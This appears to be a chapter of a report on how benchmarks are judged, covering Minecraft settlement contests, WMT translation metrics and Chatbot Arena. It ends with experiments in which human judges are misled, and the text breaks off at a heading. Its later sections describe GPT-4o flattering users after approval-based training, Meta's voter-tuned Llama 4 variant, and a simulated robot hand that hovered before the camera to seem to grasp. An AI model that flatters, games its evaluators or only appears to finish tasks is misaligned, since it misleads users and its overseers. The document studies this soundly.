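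Each quality gets a mark from 0 to 10, and the judges' instructions explain what 0, 5 and 10 mean. The organisers average the marks over all judges. These are the 2024 results from GDMC's *2024 Settlement Generation Competition*:

| Team | Adaptability | Functionality | Narrative | Aesthetics | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecificProtagonist | 5.32 | 5.57 | 7.11 | 6.41 | 6.10 |
| Shadow Wizard Money Gang | 5.02 | 5.08 | 4.45 | 5.45 | 5.00 |
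| PanderWorld | 2.80 | 5.45 | 5.55 | 5.23 | 4.76 |
| Niels-NTG | 2.55 | 4.68 | 4.43 | 5.70 | 4.34 |
| Last Minute | 2.77 | 1.82 | 1.91 | 4.05 | 2.64 |

The winning program simulates villagers who gather materials and construct buildings one by one, which may help explain its high narrative score.

*Believable Minecraft Settlements by Means of Decentralised Iterative Planning* (2023) points out that an absolute scale allows comparisons between years, which BASALT's relative ratings don't. The entry it describes scored 6.83 for narrative and 7.08 for aesthetics, well above the previous bests. GDMC's *Settlement Generation Challenge 2019*, which covered six entries, had already reported obvious improvement on the first year. But the panel changes between years, and a stricter one would give lower scores to equally good programs. The organisers publish many of the programs, so they could check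 for this by asking each new panel to score a past winner.

Entries to the Minecraft settlement contest peaked at around 20 and had fallen to 5 by 2024. The organisers' counts for the early years conflict. IEEE Conference on Games' *GDMC*, the call for the 2025 contest, lists 11 and 12 entries, while reports from the first two years give 4 and 6. The contest was on the conference's programme again in 2026.

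Taking the mean is also how the organisers deal with disagreement among judges. They planned for every judge to mark every entry, and *Comparing PCG metrics with Human Evaluation in Minecraft Settlement Generation* (2021) counts 8 judges in 2018, 11 in 2019 and 8 in 2020. Suppose, for illustration, that the scores of any two judges have a correlation of 0.5. A standard formula then predicts the correlation between the averages of two panels of eight:

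8 × 0.5 / (1 + 7 × 0.5) ≈ 0.89

Averaging scores can produce a fairly dependable ranking even from rather inconsistent judges, but it hides whether they disagree by accident or because they want different things. The organisers help with this by publishing the judges' comments. *An Examination of the Hidden Judging Criteria* analysed the comments from 2018 to 2020 and found that judges valued settlements that were easy to use, had a coherent theme and resembled real places. Theme and realism are not among the four official qualities, so an entrant who read only the rules could have missed them.

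GDMC's influence on research is easier to document than that of the other two contests. *Comparing PCG metrics with Human Evaluation in Minecraft Settlement Generation* used the judges' scores to test automatic measures of game content, and *Automated Isovist Computation for Minecraft* (2022) reused them to study what is visible from each point in a settlement. Some of this research comes from the organisers, including Victoire Hervé, who led the analysis of the comments. The 2025 call reports that at least eight universities use the contest in their classes and that students have written many theses using its software. Mike's Angels, a student team from Leiden that won in 2022, began its entry as a course project. Universiteit Leiden (2022) reports that the team added features to the contest's Python software for later entrants to use.

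## Machine translation: human judges beside automatic scores

Unlike the contests in the previous section, the annual contests now run by the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) have had both human judges and automatic scores since they began in 2006. Each year, teams translate the same new texts, people judge the translations, and programs score them. WMT therefore provides a twenty-year record of how closely automatic scores agree with human judgments of the same systems.

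*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) compared 60 systems. Participants submitted 36, and the organisers collected the other 24 from language models and online translation services. People judged translations for half of the 30 language pairs, and the other half got automatic scores only.

### How BLEU works

The best-known automatic score is BLEU, which IBM researchers published in 2002. It compares a translation with a reference translation, usually a human one, in four steps:

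1. Count the words in the system's translation that also appear in the reference, and divide by the length of the translation. A word counts at most as often as it occurs in the reference, so a system gains nothing by repeating "the".
2. Do the same for runs of two, three and four neighbouring words. This gives four fractions, p₁ to p₄.
3. Multiply the four fractions and take the fourth root.
4. If the translation is shorter than the reference, multiply by a penalty, e^(1 − r/c), where r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the translation.

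Suppose the reference is "the cat sat on the mat". The table scores three possible translations on BLEU's usual 0–100 scale.

| Translation | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | Length penalty | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the cat sat on a mat | 5/6 | 3/5 | 2/4 | 1/3 | 1 | 54 |
| the cat sat on the dog | 5/6 | 4/5 | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1 | 76 |
| the cat sat on the | 5/5 | 4/4 | 3/3 | 2/2 | 0.82 | 82 |

The only acceptable translation scores lowest, because its one changed word is in the middle of the sentence and breaks up more of the runs of matching words. Researchers add up the matches over a whole test set, so chance effects like this partly cancel out. But a system that often chooses good words that differ from the reference will lose points across the whole set.

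BLEU was still very useful to researchers. It is free, takes seconds to run, and gives two laboratories the same score for the same translations if they use the same software and test set. Before BLEU, a team needed people to read the output to find out whether a change had helped. With it, the team could try many versions overnight and publish results that others could compare with their own.

In 2006 Chris Callison-Burch, Miles Osborne and Philipp Koehn reported evidence that BLEU can misrank systems. In an evaluation that the US standards agency NIST had run the year before, the entry that human judges ranked first came sixth on BLEU. BLEU also underrated a commercial system built from hand-written rules, compared with systems that learned from translated text. This suggests that BLEU is more reliable for comparing two versions of one system than for comparing systems of different kinds.

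### Changes in how people judge

WMT's organisers have changed the human judging several times, usually to fix a specific problem.

At first, judges gave each translation two scores from 1 to 5, one for fluency and one for how much of the meaning it kept. They often disagreed on these scores but agreed more on which translation was better, so the organisers switched to rankings. Each judge ranked up to five translations of a sentence, and a ranking of five gives ten pairwise comparisons.

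With 18 systems there are 153 possible pairs, so rankings needed a lot of judging. In 2014 the organisers adopted TrueSkill, the rating method that BASALT later used. In tests on earlier WMT data, TrueSkill had predicted human comparisons more accurately than rival methods, and its uncertainty estimates could save judging time.

Rankings also don't show how good a translation is on an absolute scale, so by 2017 WMT had switched to direct scoring, in which a judge sees one translation and moves a slider between 0 and 100. Judges use the scale differently, so the organisers adjusted each score by subtracting the judge's average and dividing by the spread of that judge's scores. This method suited crowd workers, like the Mechanical Turk workers who judged BASALT in 2022. The organisers could include translations they had damaged on purpose and drop workers who failed to score them lower. For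 many languages, the workers compared the translation with a reference, so they didn't need to know the original language.

More recently, WMT has asked judges to mark errors. In the fullest version, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), professional translators highlight each error, label its type and rate it minor or major. A minor error generally subtracts 1 point and a major one 5, so a passage with one major and two minor errors scores −7. The main method since 2024 is Error Span Annotation (Kocmi, Avramidis et al., 2024, *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). Judges highlight errors and rate their severity but don't label their types, then give a score from 0 to 100. Marking the errors first should make judges more consistent than using a slider alone.

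WMT (2026) announced "contrastive" judging for 2026, which brings back comparison between systems. Song, Riley and colleagues had tested this kind of set-up in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgement*. Annotators saw two translations of the same text side by side and either marked the errors in both or just picked the better one.

### Professional translators against crowd workers

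The strongest argument for paying professionals came from a 2021 study by Markus Freitag and colleagues at Google. They had professional translators use MQM to mark errors in English-to-German and Chinese-to-English translations from the 2020 WMT contest. Three translators marked each passage, and all of them could see the whole document.

The new ranking differed substantially from WMT's. For English to German, the study covered seven machine systems and three sets of human translations. WMT's judges had ranked the human translations first, fourth and tenth, so all seven systems appeared to beat one human translation, and two of them appeared to beat another as well. The professionals ranked the human translations first, second and third.

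Both groups also gave simple scores without marking errors. The professionals still preferred the human translations, so their expertise seems to have mattered, not only the MQM method. Some automatic metrics agreed with the professionals better than the crowd workers did.

Someone who read only the WMT ranking could have concluded that the best machines were already about as good as human translators in that language pair, because the human judges missed errors that a translator would notice. Any contest that uses human judges runs the same risk.

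WMT still doesn't use professional translators as judges for every language. In 2025 professionals judged languages such as Japanese, Estonian and Icelandic, but a group that included researchers and students at Charles University judged Czech. High-performing paid crowd workers from Toloka, a data-labelling company, judged six languages, including Russian and Maasai. Employees of Cohere, an AI company with models in the contest, judged Italian.

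Machine translation has also improved since 2020. In 2025 the human translations reached the top group in only six of the 15 language pairs where people judged them.

### A contest for the metrics

Since 2008 WMT has also run a contest for automatic metrics. Entrants submit programs that score the translations from the main contest, and the organisers rank the programs by how closely their scores match the human judgments.

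Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, measure agreement in two ways. For whole systems, they ask whether the metric and the people reach the same conclusion about which of two systems is better, allowing for how certain each conclusion is. For single passages, they ask whether the metric and the people agree that one translation is better than another or that the two are tied. These are some of the results for the 14 language pairs with a human reference:

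| Metric | How it works | Whole systems | Single passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Language model asked for a score | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| Claude 4 | Language model asked for a score | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| chrF | Like BLEU, but with letters instead of words | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | Overlapping words | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| COMET-22 | Network trained on past human scores | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| Sentinel-src | Network that sees only the original text | 0.509 | 0.193 |

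Sentinel-src is a control, like the agents trained on a constant reward in the robot tasks. It never sees the translation, so a high score for it would mean the test was faulty. On single passages it has to call every pair a tie, and it is right 19% of the time, which means 19% of the pairs are ties. A program that guessed "better" or "worse" at random would therefore be right about 40% of the time, so chrF's 55% is a modest improvement on chance.

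The language models were best at ranking systems but poor at comparing single passages. Lavie and colleagues were surprised that metrics as simple as chrF beat the trained ones. They suggest that the harder and longer texts and the wider range of languages may have contributed.

A year later, language models were well ahead. Tencent's *Hy-MT3* (2026) reproduces results from the 2026 metrics contest for eight language pairs. On whole systems, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 0.924, GPT-5.6 Sol 0.920, chrF 0.890 and COMET-22 0.862. On single passages, where the organisers now used a different measure, the two language models scored about 0.74, while chrF and COMET-22 scored about 0.6.

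Part of that lead may come from a change in the references. Professional translators wrote them from scratch in 2025, but WMT warned that any references for 2026 would be machine translations that people had corrected or a program had selected. This handicaps chrF, BLEU and COMET-22, which compare each translation with the reference, but not the two language models, which didn't use one.

### Systems tuned to a metric

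Metrics become less reliable when teams also use them to optimize their translations. A team can train its system on a metric's score, or generate many translations and submit the one that scores highest. Google's engineers trained a system on BLEU in 2016, and its BLEU score rose while human ratings stayed flat.

In the 2025 contest, the organisers combined five automatic scores, two from language models and three from trained metrics, into a preliminary ranking. Tencent's Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in all but one language pair. When people judged the translations, it did considerably worse than the top systems, and Gemini 2.5 Pro won 14 language pairs. Shy-hunyuan-MT was still the best of the smaller open systems, so the automatic scores had overrated a strong system.

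The organisers had warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) that the automatic ranking might favour systems that use metrics to choose among their own outputs, and said that the human ranking would replace it. They later noted that some entrants had trained directly on one of the five scores, though this doesn't prove that tuning caused all of Shy-hunyuan-MT's fall.

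Lavie and colleagues provide broader evidence. They recalculated each metric's agreement with people on whole systems after setting aside systems that "hill-climb" metrics:

| Metric | All systems | Without the hill-climbers |
|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| MetricX-25 (trained on past human scores) | 0.711 | 0.756 |
| Sentinel-cand (sees only the translation) | 0.572 | 0.684 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.769 |
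| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| GEMBA-v2 (language model) | 0.811 | 0.819 |

With every system included, COMET-22 agreed with human judges much less than BLEU did. Without the hill-climbers, the two metrics were level. We would expect this if teams had tuned their systems to trained metrics like COMET-22 and gained more on those metrics than with human judges. BLEU's agreement hardly changed, probably because few teams still tune to it. A crude metric can therefore be a better check than a sophisticated one if teams optimise only for the sophisticated one.

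Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *In the Blind*, show what happens when a metric does the choosing. WMT needed reference translations for language pairs that had none. The researchers collected candidates from seven models, using up to five different prompts for each, and had three trained metrics choose the best translation of each of 3,277 documents. A language detector flagged 154 of the winners as being in the wrong language. In 51 of the 198 documents meant to be in Kazakh, the metrics had preferred fluent Russian. (Nine of the 154 were false alarms, because the detector confused Indonesian with Malay.)

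A penalty for the wrong language removed all 154 wrong-language translations, but the metrics still weren't good at choosing. People later judged the improved selection on a 100-point scale. It matched the strongest systems in the contest where the program had picked a leading model's translation, but scored up to 17 points below them where it had picked something else.

The researchers' own tests suggest why. Across all candidates, the three metrics' scores correlated with one another at 0.79 to 0.87, mainly because all three separated usable translations from broken ones. On the 1,409 passages that people had rated best in 2025, the metrics' correlations with human scores were 0.50, 0.17 and 0.07. Choosing the best of many candidates means comparing good translations with one another, which is where the metrics were weakest.

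### Blind spots of language-model judges

Language models are replacing the trained metrics. Cohere's *North Small Translate* (2026) reports that metrics such as xCOMET and MetricX no longer match human judgments well, and uses GPT-5.6 Sol as its judge instead. A language model has its own biases, but it can follow an instruction to check the target language, which would have prevented the Kazakh mistake.

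A language model used as a judge may favour its own translations. *Hy-MT3* scores systems with TransRubric, Tencent's scoring program, which averages the marks of two language models, one of them DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Among the systems that reason before answering, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash comes first with 94.1, ahead of Kimi-K3.1-Pro and GPT-6.1 Sol at 92.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 91.8. *Hy-MT3* also gives scores from a different judge, an open model from OpenAI, which puts Claude Opus 5.5 first with 83.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fourth with 82.7. The judges differ in other ways too, so this doesn't prove that DeepSeek's model favours its own translations, but a reader should trust neither ranking without human judgments.

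*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes a language-model metric that ranked machine translations corrected by people at the top, with an average position of 1.3. Translations that people wrote from scratch averaged 13.3. The corrected translations may have been more polished, or the metric may score text higher when it stays close to the structure of the original, as machine translations tend to, and penalise the freer choices of human translators. According to the paper, only human judgments can distinguish between these explanations.

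Tencent also compared TransRubric with ten professional annotators on 651 translations between Chinese and English. The annotators' scores for the same translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points, against 3.3 for ten runs of TransRubric. *Hy-MT3* presents TransRubric as more stable on this basis, but the comparison isn't quite fair because it sets ten different people against one program run ten times. A program with a consistent bias would also give stable scores.

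Experts revised the ten annotators' marks and averaged them to produce a standard. Given two translations of the same text, TransRubric matched the standard's ranking 59.9% of the time, while the annotators averaged 54.7%, even though the test should have favoured them because their marks had helped to set the standard. A good automatic judge can apparently be more accurate than one typical person on one passage. The value of human judging comes from combining many people's judgments, ideally experts'. WMT had two people mark each passage in 2025.

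### Cheap scores for daily work

WMT's results support using automatic scores for daily work and human judges for the final evaluation. Automatic scores are good at detecting broken output and large improvements, which is most of what a team needs while building a system. They are least reliable when the systems are all good, or when someone has already used the score to train a system or choose its outputs. Both are usually true by the time a team wants to announce that it has the best system. The BASALT organisers reached the same conclusion for Minecraft agents, but WMT has far more evidence for it.

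This division of labor works only if the automatic scores don't decide which systems people judge. In 2025, WMT used the automatic ranking to choose about 18 systems per language pair for human judging, and the others kept their automatic rank as their official result. A system that the metrics undervalued could therefore miss the human judging that would have corrected its rank. For 2026, WMT planned to have people judge every system except obviously broken ones, and to publish no automatic ranking beforehand. To make this affordable, it would choose which translations to show the judges as the results came in.

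Human judges can also miss important qualities in a translation. In 2025, translations of literary texts got the highest marks of any text type, which surprised the organisers because fiction is supposed to be hard to translate. This may be partly because the literary texts, unlike those in some other categories, weren't filtered to select difficult passages. Kocmi and colleagues also suggest that judges who look for errors may give high marks to an error-free translation that loses the author's voice.

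## Chatbot Arena: public votes as a benchmark

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks AI chatbots. Anyone can type any request and vote on the answers, whereas WMT recruits its judges and chooses the texts they read. Researchers at UC Berkeley and other universities launched the site in spring 2023, and it soon became the best-known public ranking of language models.

### How a vote becomes a rank

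Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe how the site worked in its first year:

1. A visitor types a request. The site supplies no sample requests, so that people ask what they really want to know.
2. The site picks two models and shows their answers side by side without names.
3. The visitor can continue the conversation with both models, then votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad".
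4. The site reveals the names.
5. A Bradley–Terry model fits all the votes together and gives each model a rating on the Elo scale.

The organisers chose pairwise comparison because they couldn't expect thousands of strangers to mark answers by the same standard. They filtered out conversations that mentioned a model or its maker by name. They also paired models of similar strength more often, since those results are the least certain. They corrected for this uneven sampling when fitting the ratings.

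Chatbot Arena voters set the task and judge the result. In BASALT, raters compared videos against a description the organisers had written, so they had to guess what the organisers would want. Chatbot Arena voters know what they wanted, but they may not know whether an answer is true, especially if they asked in order to find out.

By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people. It later became LMArena, and then Arena in January 2026. It now has more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes, with separate rankings for text, web development, images, video and agents. In August 2026 the text ranking covered 394 models and drew on 7.9 million votes, according to Mehr News' *رتبه بندی مدلهای هوش مصنوعی*.

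The site is also a business that earns its revenue by selling evaluations to AI labs and other companies, and it names OpenAI, Google and xAI among the firms it works with (LMArena, 2026). Investors valued it at $3.1 billion in October 2026, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*. Because Arena's income depends partly on companies whose models it ranks, its rules on testing and disclosure matter more than they did when it was a university project.

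The top models are separated by small margins. In the text ranking for 9–15 November 2026, reproduced in IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 1526 points and a model from the Chinese company Z.ai came 28th with 1482. With a 44-point gap, voters who choose a winner should prefer the first model to the 28th about 56% of the time.

### The 2024 check on the voters

Chiang and colleagues compared the votes with more careful judgments. They randomly selected 160 battles between GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 13B, and 160 between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Berkeley graduate students judged the same answers without knowing which model had written which. They checked the facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each battle.

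| | GPT-4 Turbo against Llama 2 13B | GPT-4 Turbo against GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the public and each expert | 73% and 78% | 74% and 83% |
| Agreement between the two experts | 90% | 79% |
| GPT-4 Turbo's win rate with the public | 81% | 76% |
| GPT-4 Turbo's win rate with each expert | 89% and 87% | 83% and 89% |

Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement between experts to requests with no single right answer. They attribute the extra disagreement between experts and the public mostly to voters who made mistakes or missed factual errors.

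The public still picked the right winner overall, but by a smaller margin than the experts did. Ignoring ties, the 81% win rate from public votes corresponds to a lead of about 254 Elo points, while the experts' win rates against Llama 2 correspond to 330 to 370. Careless votes narrow the gap because they pull every win rate towards 50%.

This check was sensible but easy. GPT-4 Turbo was so much stronger than its two opponents that voters could miss many errors and still rank the models correctly. The leading models of 2026 win 51% or 52% of their contests with one another, so a small bias shared among voters could reverse their order. The 2024 figures don't show how often the public and experts would agree on such close pairs.

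### Length, formatting and tone

Voters can see at a glance that an answer is long, well laid out and friendly, but checking whether it is correct takes minutes. Surge AI, a company that sells human-labelled data to AI developers, disagreed with 52% of the 500 votes it reviewed. In one example, voters preferred an answer that had invented a line from *The Wizard of Oz*. Surge AI has a commercial interest in showing that unpaid voters are unreliable, and its figure is about twice the highest rate of disagreement that Chiang and colleagues found. Some of the difference may be because Chiang and colleagues chose lopsided pairs, which are easier to judge.

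Arena corrects its ratings for style. The correction adds the difference in style between the two answers to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u_A − u_B + β(x_A − x_B)))

Here x measures a feature of the answer, such as its length or its number of headings, lists or bold phrases, and each feature has its own β. The fit estimates the β values and the ratings together from all the votes. It can do this because the same model sometimes writes a long answer and sometimes a short one, so the fit can measure how much length helps when the models stay the same.

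Suppose model A beats model B 60% of the time, a lead of 70 points, and A's answers are much longer. If the fitted effect of this difference in length is 52 points, A's corrected lead is 18 points. A third model, C, writes as briefly as B and leads it by 40 points, so C ranks behind A before the correction and ahead of A after it.

When the organisers introduced the correction in August 2024, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model that had ranked surprisingly high, fell below most of the leading models. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B rose in the rankings.

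The correction can go too far or not far enough. A longer answer may win because it is more complete, and the formula can't distinguish this from padding, so it may penalise a model for being thorough. The correction also removes only the features that someone has thought to count, and flattery and unearned confidence are much harder to measure than headings.

### The best of many variants

Developers can test unreleased models on the site under codenames. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that this gave a few large companies an unfair advantage. Several of them worked at Cohere, which has models on the site, and they began the study after one of those models seemed to appear less often than its rivals.

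"The Leaderboard Illusion" draws on about 5,800 Chatbot Arena battles, collected from January to March 2025, in which unnamed models were asked who had trained them. It identified 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google, 7 from Amazon and none from academic laboratories. Chatbot Arena published a score only for the version a company released, so a company could test many versions, release the one with the highest score and never reveal the others.

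Choosing the highest score inflates it even if all the variants are equally good. Singh and colleagues start from the uncertainty in a rating based on n votes against evenly matched opponents:

standard error = (400 / ln 10) × 2 / √n ≈ 347 / √n

With 3,000 votes, the standard error is 6.3 points. This estimate fits the published rankings well. Gemini 4 Carbon had 4,273 votes in November 2026, so its standard error should be about 5.3 points. The ranking gives a margin of ±10, roughly twice that.

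Suppose a company submits several variants, each with a true rating of 1400, and each gets 3,000 votes. Some will score above 1400 by chance. The table shows how far above 1400 the highest-scoring one should be on average, and how much of that error remains after release if the site pools the old votes with new ones.

| Variants tested | Excess at release | After 2,000 new votes | After 20,000 new votes |
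|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 9.8 | 5.9 | 1.3 |
| 27 | 12.7 | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| 50 | 14.3 | 8.6 | 1.9 |

Singh and colleagues estimate the effect of luck alone at 17.7 points for 50 variants, using an approximation that runs a little high. Arena replied with its own estimate of about 11, so the two sides roughly agree. The effect is small, but the gaps between models are small too. In the November 2026 ranking, 14 points separated third place from ninth.

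Singh and colleagues disagree with Arena much more about variants that differ in quality. They simulated a family of such variants and found that testing 20 of them raised the best score by about 50 points. *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical reply, objects that this result depends entirely on how widely the researchers chose to spread the variants' ratings. It adds that the simulation mixes luck with real differences in quality, and that helping developers find their best model is "part of a benchmark's job".

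Both objections are fair. If 50 variants have true ratings with a standard deviation of 20 points, and each gets 3,000 votes, the winner should score about 47 points above the family's average. About 43 of those points reflect its true rating, so new votes will remove only the other 4.

But a variant that is really better at winning votes isn't necessarily better at anything else. If a company tries several styles of answer and keeps the most popular, more votes won't erase its gain, because the new voters have the same tastes as the old ones. A company that submits a single model, chosen for its performance on other tests, doesn't get this advantage. The advantage also depends on how many variants each company can make and test, which has little to do with the quality of the model the public uses.

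Singh and colleagues also ran a small experiment on the site. They submitted the same model twice under different names, and it scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models scoring in between. Arena pointed out that the margins of error overlap, so the two scores are consistent with each other. That is correct, but this random variation is also why a company gains from submitting a model twice and publishing only the higher score. When they submitted two different versions of a larger model, the scores were 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

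Arena also denied that its policy was secret or favoured anyone. It had published rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024, and any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for. It promised to state this more clearly. If a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, Arena would also label the model's score "provisional" until it had 2,000 new votes. Based on the table above, the score would still include about 60% of the boost from luck at that point, though a few points matter little unless the models' scores are close.

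Arena turned down the researchers' main request, to publish the score of every variant. The programmer Simon Willison found its first reply disappointing because it didn't address this kind of cherry-picking. Publishing every score would have taken little effort and let readers see whether a model's score was typical of its family or the best of 27. As of 2026, Arena's *FAQ* still describes the older arrangement, under which only a publicly released model gets a place on the leaderboard.

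### Unequal access to the votes

Private testing also gives companies data, since a company that runs its own model receives every request the site sends to it. Developers whose models run on someone else's computers can often use only public data or ask for 20% of the data that involves their models.

Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) shared 29.7% and 41 fully open-source models shared 8.9%. Arena objected that open models made up 40.9% of its battles, not 8.8%. The dispute is mostly about which models count as open, because the researchers' figures for open-weight and open-source models add up to 38.6%. Arena also said that it shows the strongest models more often to give visitors a better experience.

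To test whether this data helps, the researchers trained three versions of a small language model on datasets of the same size but with different shares of Arena data. They compared each version with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from the site, using GPT-4o as the judge.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
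|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while general knowledge stayed about the same or fell slightly. Arena replied that the result is not evidence about human votes, because ArenaHard is a fixed set of questions with an AI judge. The result is some evidence about them, since rankings on ArenaHard closely match those on the site. But the experiment measures GPT-4o's preferences, and training on Arena data could have improved a model's results with that judge more than it would with people.

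MMLU is also a narrow check, because it uses multiple-choice questions and a model might have become much better at conversation without knowing more facts. The experiment still shows that a developer with more of the site's data can prepare specifically for the site.

### Llama 4

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Singh and colleagues, reports that Meta privately tested 27 variants before releasing its Llama 4 models in April 2025. The variant Meta made public ranked second on the leaderboard, but it was not the version that developers could download.

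According to The Decoder's *Popular AI benchmark LMArena allegedly favors large providers, study claims*, Meta acknowledged after users complained that it had optimised a chatbot specifically for the benchmark. The ordinary version of the model, Maverick, did much worse when it entered the ranking.

In an example from Surge AI, the tuned version, when asked what time it was, produced several bulleted options with bold text and emojis but never answered the question.

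Luck can't explain much of Maverick's fall, because the best of 27 equally good variants would gain only about 13 points by chance. Meta had changed the model's behaviour to suit the voters, and the voters responded as intended. Unlike the agent in the boat race, Meta's engineers knew the measure was only a proxy, so this was specification gaming by people, as in the first Loebner contest.

The leaderboard's rules are partly to blame, because they let a company earn publicity with one model and release another. Voters could not have noticed the switch because model names are hidden during a vote. People discovered it by comparing the released model with the one on the site.

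### GPT-4o and the cost of approval

Later the same month, OpenAI had a similar problem with its own users' approval. On 25 April it updated GPT-4o, the model most people used in ChatGPT, and users soon complained that the new version flattered them and praised obviously bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

In early May, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The company also acknowledged that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

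Automatic evaluations of the update looked good, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and relied on the evaluation and trial results.

The same kind of human judgment helped train this model and then graded it, a weakness that BASALT has in a milder form. OpenAI trained the model partly on whether users liked its answers and then asked other users whether they liked them, so flattery improved both results. A warning could have come only from a different kind of check, such as a tester asking whether the answers were good for the user.

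Arena voters compare two answers from unnamed models, while ChatGPT users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to a single answer from a product they may use every day. Both measures record how someone feels immediately after reading an answer, so they miss harm that comes later, such as the results of a bad decision that a chatbot encouraged.

The episode shows that a modest change in how much weight approval gets can produce behaviour that users dislike once they have seen enough of it. It doesn't show that approval is useless as a training signal, because OpenAI had used human preferences for years without such obvious trouble, and a thumbs-down often means that something went wrong.

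### The case for public votes

Despite these problems, public votes avoid some serious faults of fixed tests. Chiang and colleagues point out that the questions in a fixed test can leak into training data, and a model can then score well by remembering the answers. Arena has no answer key to leak, and its visitors keep bringing new requests. Many of those requests, such as a poem or a travel plan, have no right answer that a program could check.

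The requests are also varied. Chiang and colleagues sorted them into 600 topics, and the largest made up only 1% of the total. *Chatbot Arena* was therefore a much broader test than a small team could have written.

However, Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the requests their models received in December 2024 were repeated word for word in January. Training on one month's requests therefore helps a model prepare for the next month's ranking. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) similarly warns that models may overfit to the formats and subjects popular on the site.

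The users are real but not typical. Chiang and colleagues expected them to be mostly hobbyists and researchers, and one released set of 33,000 conversations contains dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. This affects the ranking because a model's lead depends on what people ask. When an AI model judged the answers, GPT-4 beat Llama 2 70B on 97% of a sample of requests to program a game in Python, but on only 53% of requests for film recommendations. If visitors asked for more film recommendations and fewer games, GPT-4's rating would fall even if neither model changed.

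The mix of requests changes over time. Russian requests grew from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. Models that the site no longer shows keep ratings based on an earlier mix, so comparing their ratings with those of newer models is risky, even on the same leaderboard. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing, although the site officially listed only 47 as retired.

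Another worry is that the voters change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million votes, cast from May 2023 to August 2024, on pairs of unchanged models. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17% and rose by about 1.7 percentage points a month for a given pair. Among the 14 pairs that met often in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, with an increase in every pair.

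Harder requests don't seem to explain this, because the rise also appears in easy English requests and in each of the seven most common languages. A changing crowd doesn't seem to explain it either, because the same voters, identified imperfectly by internet address, became harsher over time. People who arrived later were also harsher from their first recorded vote. Chen and colleagues conclude that people's standards rose as AI improved.

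The rankings were unaffected. When voters did choose a winner in 2024, the stronger model's share of wins showed no trend. This is good evidence for using pairwise comparisons, because voters' standards can rise without changing which of two answers they prefer. Absolute marks, such as those in the Minecraft settlement contest, call for more caution, because a judge's 6 out of 10 may mean something different a few years later. Chen and colleagues show that organisers can correct for most of the drift by having people judge some unchanged models in each period.

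Chiang and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that their votes measured a model's helpfulness but not its safety. Arena has since added measures that depend less on a voter's first impression. Mehr News reports that the text and search rankings gained a factuality score in 2026, based on extracting and checking the claims in an answer. UA.News describes a new alignment ranking that covers unauthorised actions, false attributions and false claims to have finished a task. A person comparing two polished answers would often miss these problems.

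## Experiments in which human judges are misled

Arena's voters miss factual errors because checking an answer takes longer than voting on it. Training an AI system on human approval can make this worse, because the system gets the same reward for appearing to do a task as for doing it when judges can't tell the difference. This is the strongest objection to human-judged benchmarks for alignment.

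### The robot hand and the camera

The best-known example comes from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), in which researchers trained a simulated hand on people's choices between pairs of video clips. The hand seemed to grasp an object by hovering between it and the camera.

The trick didn't require any intent to deceive. In a flat image, a hand in front of an object looks much like a hand gripping it, so people would have preferred either to a hand far from the object. The reward model learned to predict those choices and gave both hovering and gripping a high reward. Reinforcement learning settled on hovering, presumably because it is easier.

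The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth. They could do this because they had already noticed the trick and could work out what the judges were missing. A hovering hand is easy to spot from the side, but a false step in a long argument or a bug in a program is much harder to notice.

### Training language models on approval

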